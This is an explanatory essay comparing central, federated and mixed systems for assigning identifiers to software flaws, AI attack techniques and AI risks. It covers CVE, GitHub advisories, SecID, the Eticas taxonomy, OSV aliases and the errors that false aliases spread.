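European law requires makers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the form has fields for CVE and EUVD identifiers, but neither is required for this warning. Officials may therefore receive a report with no identifier and have to match it to a public record later.

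GitHub, the largest site for sharing software code, publishes advisories with codes such as GHSA-jfh8-c2jp-5v3q, which is for the Log4j flaw, CVE-2021-44228. The codes contain no year, product or rank, so later corrections don't make them misleading. Developers can publish an advisory before a CVE number exists and add the number afterwards. GitHub is also a CNA, which means it can assign CVE numbers, so a small project can get both codes in one place.

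### SecID

SecID, a project of the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, gives people a uniform way to write codes that others have issued for flaws and attacks, and issues none of its own. Seifried's *SecID* gives the example secid:ttp/mitre.org/attack#T1059.003. Its parts are the type of entry (here an attacker's technique), the publisher, the catalog and the original code. An edition can follow the catalog's name.

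SecID marks some catalogs as needing an edition because their codes can change meaning. A01 in OWASP's web list, for example, meant different things in 2017 and 2021. If a user leaves the edition out, SecID returns every match with advice on choosing between them. The same response would help someone who finds LLM06 in an old audit.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *SecID*, a user who doesn't know the publisher can also search with just the type and the code. But SecID doesn't record relationships, so it can't show that AML.T0115.000 replaced AML.T0019. It also finds pages by fitting codes into patterns, so it might return an address for a code whose entry no longer exists.

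SecID identifies publishers by their internet domains, which are already unique but can change. If a new foundation took over CVE, every SecID code with mitre.org in it would name the wrong publisher, and SecID would have to rename the codes or keep the old domain as a label. Seifried describes a federated version, in which publishers would run their own lookup services, as only a proposal.

### Web addresses as identifiers

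The AI auditing company Eticas uses web addresses as identifiers for AI risks. As with SecID, the domain prevents collisions with other publishers' identifiers. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes 70 current subcategories and a promise that addresses will keep working in later versions. Eticas has retired one category, seven sub-groups and twenty-five subcategories, and their old addresses redirect readers. ATLAS has retired fewer entries but published no redirects.

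A redirect can mislead readers when the new category is broader than the old one. Eticas used to have a subcategory called pii-leakage, which covered leaks of personal information. In version 3 it redirects to sensitive-information-leakage, which also covers confidential business information. If a 2025 audit reported five cases of pii-leakage, someone who followed the link today could think that some of them concerned trade secrets. Eticas records the taxonomy version with each audit, so a careful reader can avoid this mistake.

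The change of address was partly avoidable. Eticas had put the risk's name in the address, so a new name required a new address. A numbered address could have stayed the same if only the name had changed, but here the meaning changed too.

A web address also depends on someone renewing the domain. If Eticas closed, its addresses could stop working or come under someone else's control. Others could copy the files Eticas publishes under an open licence, but these cover only 32 of the 70 subcategories. The other 38 are still in development and not public.

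### A registry that postponed its retirement rules

In June 2026 the company Charm Security proposed a registry of the psychological tricks scammers use, to which banks and other authorised organisations would contribute entries. The registry's identifiers are modelled on CVE's but add a code for the type of scam (Ben, Rahav and colleagues, 2026, *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework*). For example, HVE-2026-AUTH-0042 identifies a scam in which a caller impersonates an authority.

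That example is the "grandparent scam", in which a caller claims that a relative needs bail money. Ben and colleagues file it under AUTH, but their list puts fake calls about relatives in trouble, including demands for bail, under FAM (family emergencies). Another editor could reasonably move the record, and its code would then either change or indicate the wrong type.

Under the framework, editors won't renumber old records when they add a new type. The policy for retiring types is left to version 2, along with rules for scams that fit several types. Records could spread to banks before anyone has decided what happens to a code whose type disappears. Charm Security already accredits partners in a pilot scheme, so it needs to settle the retirement policy soon. The company could also leave the type out of future codes, because each record stores the type in a separate field.

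### What it costs to match records

Federation moves work from issuers to users, who have to decide whether CIRCL's record, GitHub's advisory and the EU's entry describe the same flaw. Jericho (2026), in *VDB Woes*, a series on running vulnerability databases, writes that the two biggest difficulties are the time analysis takes and the fact that the work never ends. Users want more detail and faster updates with fewer mistakes, while the number of records keeps growing.

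The number of crosswalks also grows faster than the number of catalogs. Linking every pair among n catalogs takes n(n − 1)/2 crosswalks, which is 10 for five catalogs and 45 for ten. If one of the ten serves as a shared catalog and the others map only to it, nine crosswalks are enough. But these mappings lose any distinctions that the shared catalog doesn't make, and a revision to it can break all nine.

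For individual flaws, the most common shortcut is the alias, another code for the same flaw. The Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format, which Google introduced in 2021, lists these codes in a field called "aliases". If two codes are aliases, any fix for one in a piece of software must also fix the other. A separate field, "related", is for similar but distinct flaws, such as the same mistake in two programs that don't share code.

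Software can use the aliases to sort records into groups:

1. Pick a record that isn't in a group yet.
2. Add every record that it lists as an alias, and every record that lists it.
3. Do the same for each record just added, until there are no new ones.
4. Start again with another ungrouped record.

Suppose CVE-A lists no aliases, a GitHub advisory and a CIRCL record each list CVE-A as an alias, and a record in a database of Python flaws lists the GitHub advisory. Starting from CVE-A, the software finds the GitHub and CIRCL records, then finds the Python record through the GitHub one. It groups all four, although the Python and CIRCL records don't list each other. The software ignores the "related" field because following it would merge separate flaws.

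### One false alias

This method finds matches that no single editor recorded, but it also spreads mistakes. If another flaw has a group of 6 records, and the editor of the Python database mistakenly pastes one of their codes into an entry in the group of 4, the software joins the two groups.

A group of n records contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that the software treats as the same flaw. Before the mistake, the groups of 4 and 6 records had 6 and 15 pairs, or 21 in total. The combined group of 10 has 45. The 24 extra pairs (4 × 6) each match a record from the first group with one from the second, and all are false, so a single wrong entry has made more than half of the pairs wrong.

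If a false alias groups two flaws together, a company could install the fix for one and see the alerts for both disappear. Deleting the alias and rerunning the grouping repairs the groups, as long as no other database has copied the mistake. It doesn't help a company that has already overwritten the original codes with a group number.

Several checks can catch such errors. Software could join groups only when two records list each other, but it would then miss many true matches because older records often don't mention newer ones. It could also ask a person to approve unusually large groups. GCVE's "not equal" link allows a more precise check, since a group that contains two records marked "not equal" must include a mistake.

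### Why AI entries invite false aliases

Reports of ordinary software flaws often identify the faulty file, the affected versions and the fix, so an editor can check whether two reports describe the same flaw. Reports of AI flaws often contain little more than a prompt and the model's answer, which makes this check harder.

Suppose one prompt makes assistants A and B, which run on different models, reveal private emails. Retraining A's model won't protect B, so under OSV's test the two flaws are related but not aliases. An editor, or a program that compares text, could easily mark them as aliases because the reports have the same prompt, nearly the same output and perhaps the same title.

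If the 4 records in the earlier example were about assistant A and the 6 about assistant B, a company might close all 10 alerts after A's maker announced a fix, and keep using B. The opposite mistake is also possible when two products with different names use the same faulty model. One fix would repair both, but outsiders may have no way to know that.

As people use AI to match records, they will need to know which links a person has checked. Dulaunoy describes an optional GCVE annotation that can identify the model that produced the information and record whether anyone reviewed it. As a precaution, a program could show users unreviewed aliases but leave them out when grouping records.

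Classes of attack are even easier to merge by mistake, because there is no fix to test whether two entries are the same. OWASP's 2025 list treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. If someone entered both AML.T0051 (prompt injection) and AML.T0054 (jailbreak) as aliases of LLM01:2025, the two ATLAS techniques would also become aliases of each other. Software can catch this by flagging any group that contains two current entries from one catalog. Some flagged groups would contain real duplicates, such as NIST's three codes for model poisoning, so a person would have to check them.

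Expert mappings can have the same problem. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list pii-leakage as an exact match both to a risk in IBM's AI Risk Atlas and to a control, "Prevent PII leakage", in the AI standard AIUC-1. Elsewhere they say they avoid equating harms with the activities that control them, because these are different kinds of things. Software that chained the two matches would treat a leak and the safeguard against leaks as the same entry.

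According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, the MIT AI Risk Repository lists more than 1,700 risks and avoids false merges by keeping equivalent risks from different frameworks as separate entries. This preserves each framework's description of a risk, but it makes the total unusable as an estimate of how many distinct risks there are.

### Central, federated and mixed arrangements

In a mixed arrangement, several bodies issue identifiers, but most link their records to one main series. Identifiers for software flaws already come close to this, because the EU, GitHub and GCVE include CVE numbers in their records. The table compares the three options.

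| | Central registry | Federated scheme | Mixed arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | one list prevents collisions and helps people find duplicates | prefixes prevent collisions, but one flaw can have many codes | one main code for most flaws, with others linked to it |
| If an issuer closes | a failure at the centre can stop new codes for everyone | the other issuers continue, but someone must preserve the lost issuer's records | other issuers continue, but new records lack a main code |
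| Speed | depends on how many organisations the registry authorises | each issuer can publish at once | issuers publish at once and add the main code later |
| Consistent granularity | one set of rules, which issuers may still read differently | each issuer sets its own boundaries | consistent only in the main series |
| Cost to users | low, except for cases the registry leaves out | high, because users choose sources and match records | moderate, because most records share a common link |
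| Room for disagreement | a dispute ends in a ruling or a note on the record | every side can publish its own record | the main record stands, and other records can oppose it |

The best choice depends on whether the identifiers are for single flaws or for kinds of attack.

### Flaws and incidents

The main argument for a central registry is that someone who hears about a dangerous flaw can search for one number and find every affected product and fix. This matters most in an emergency, when people have little time to work out whether several records describe the same flaw. A central registry also gives suppliers, governments and insurers a shared number to use in contracts and reports.

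Supporters of federation can reply that the shared number may arrive late or never. The French software company XWiki used to get CVE numbers through another organisation, and delays could make it harder to coordinate fixes with security advisories (LorinaB, 2026, *XWiki et CryptPad*). On 2 December XWiki became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it can now assign the numbers itself. A central registry can therefore solve much of the speed problem by authorising more issuers.

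The stronger argument for federation is that a central registry excludes some findings. CVE leaves out flaws in one organisation's own web application and often leaves out jailbreaks. GCVE accepts records about cloud services, single deployments and corrections, so an issuer could give a jailbreak an identifier without first deciding whether it is a vulnerability. Two issuers that disagree can both publish. Dulaunoy argues that this suits a field in which people dispute, extend and reinterpret findings after publication.

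The counterargument is that users need an answer as well as a record of the debate. If a bank trusts one group of issuers and its insurer trusts another, they may count different numbers of flaws in the same chatbot, and both counts would be correct under GCVE's rules. A malicious or careless issuer can also publish misleading records, and each user has to notice and block that issuer.

Federation also depends on central services. VulDB reports that the EU and CIRCL fund GCVE, and CIRCL maintains the directory and the main software. Dulaunoy points out that a directory is small and easy to copy, so it would be easier to rescue than a whole database. Many people may still come to rely on CIRCL's public website, which combines more than 25 sources, even though GCVE says it is not meant to be the single authority.

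No one has measured which system is faster or more accurate. Dulaunoy's evaluation is qualitative, and he leaves to future work a comparison of speed, coverage and false positives in central and decentralised systems, along with better guidance on duplicates. For now, the mixed arrangement is the most sensible for AI flaws. A flaw in a product that customers must fix should have a CVE number where the rules allow it, and other flaws can have a GCVE or AVID code. When a flaw has both kinds of identifier, issuers should link them.

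An incident, such as a fraud that used a fake video, needs a slightly different arrangement because it has no fix that people could use to test whether two reports match. It does have a date, a place and a victim, and those facts can link records in separate databases unless privacy rules require one database to hide the victim's name.

### Kinds of attack

Fast numbering matters less for classes of attack. A week's delay in numbering a new technique rarely stops a company from fixing its product, but an unclear boundary between two techniques affects every later count of them. This favours central control, because one editor can set the boundaries and publish them in numbered releases. If ATLAS were the only catalog, nobody would need a crosswalk between AML.T0051 and LLM01.

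But a single catalog would have to serve people with different purposes. A defender wants to separate techniques that need different alarms, while an auditor wants to separate risks that need different tests. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that research, software development, policy and auditing each call for a different structure, and that the field needs several frameworks. A central editor isn't always consistent either. MITRE, for example, has outdated links between ATLAS and ATT&CK.

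Supporters of a single catalog can rightly say that the variety is partly historical, because separate organisations wrote lists at about the same time. They are also right that nobody needs several near-identical codes for direct prompt injection. But a merger would require NIST, OWASP, MITRE and Cisco to give up control, and users to convert their records. The merged codes would also follow whichever editor's category boundaries were adopted.

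The AI attack catalogs are already a loose federation. Prefixes such as AML and NISTAML prevent collisions, but the catalogs have no common way to state that one entry is narrower than another or has replaced it. GCVE's links show that separate issuers can share such a method without agreeing on definitions. With such a method, MITRE could have recorded after the July merge that the old AML.T0019, for poisoned datasets, was a subset of AML.T0115, for poisoned files in general. OWASP, D3FEND and every company whose alarms used the old code could then have read that record and decided for themselves whether the broader code was good enough.
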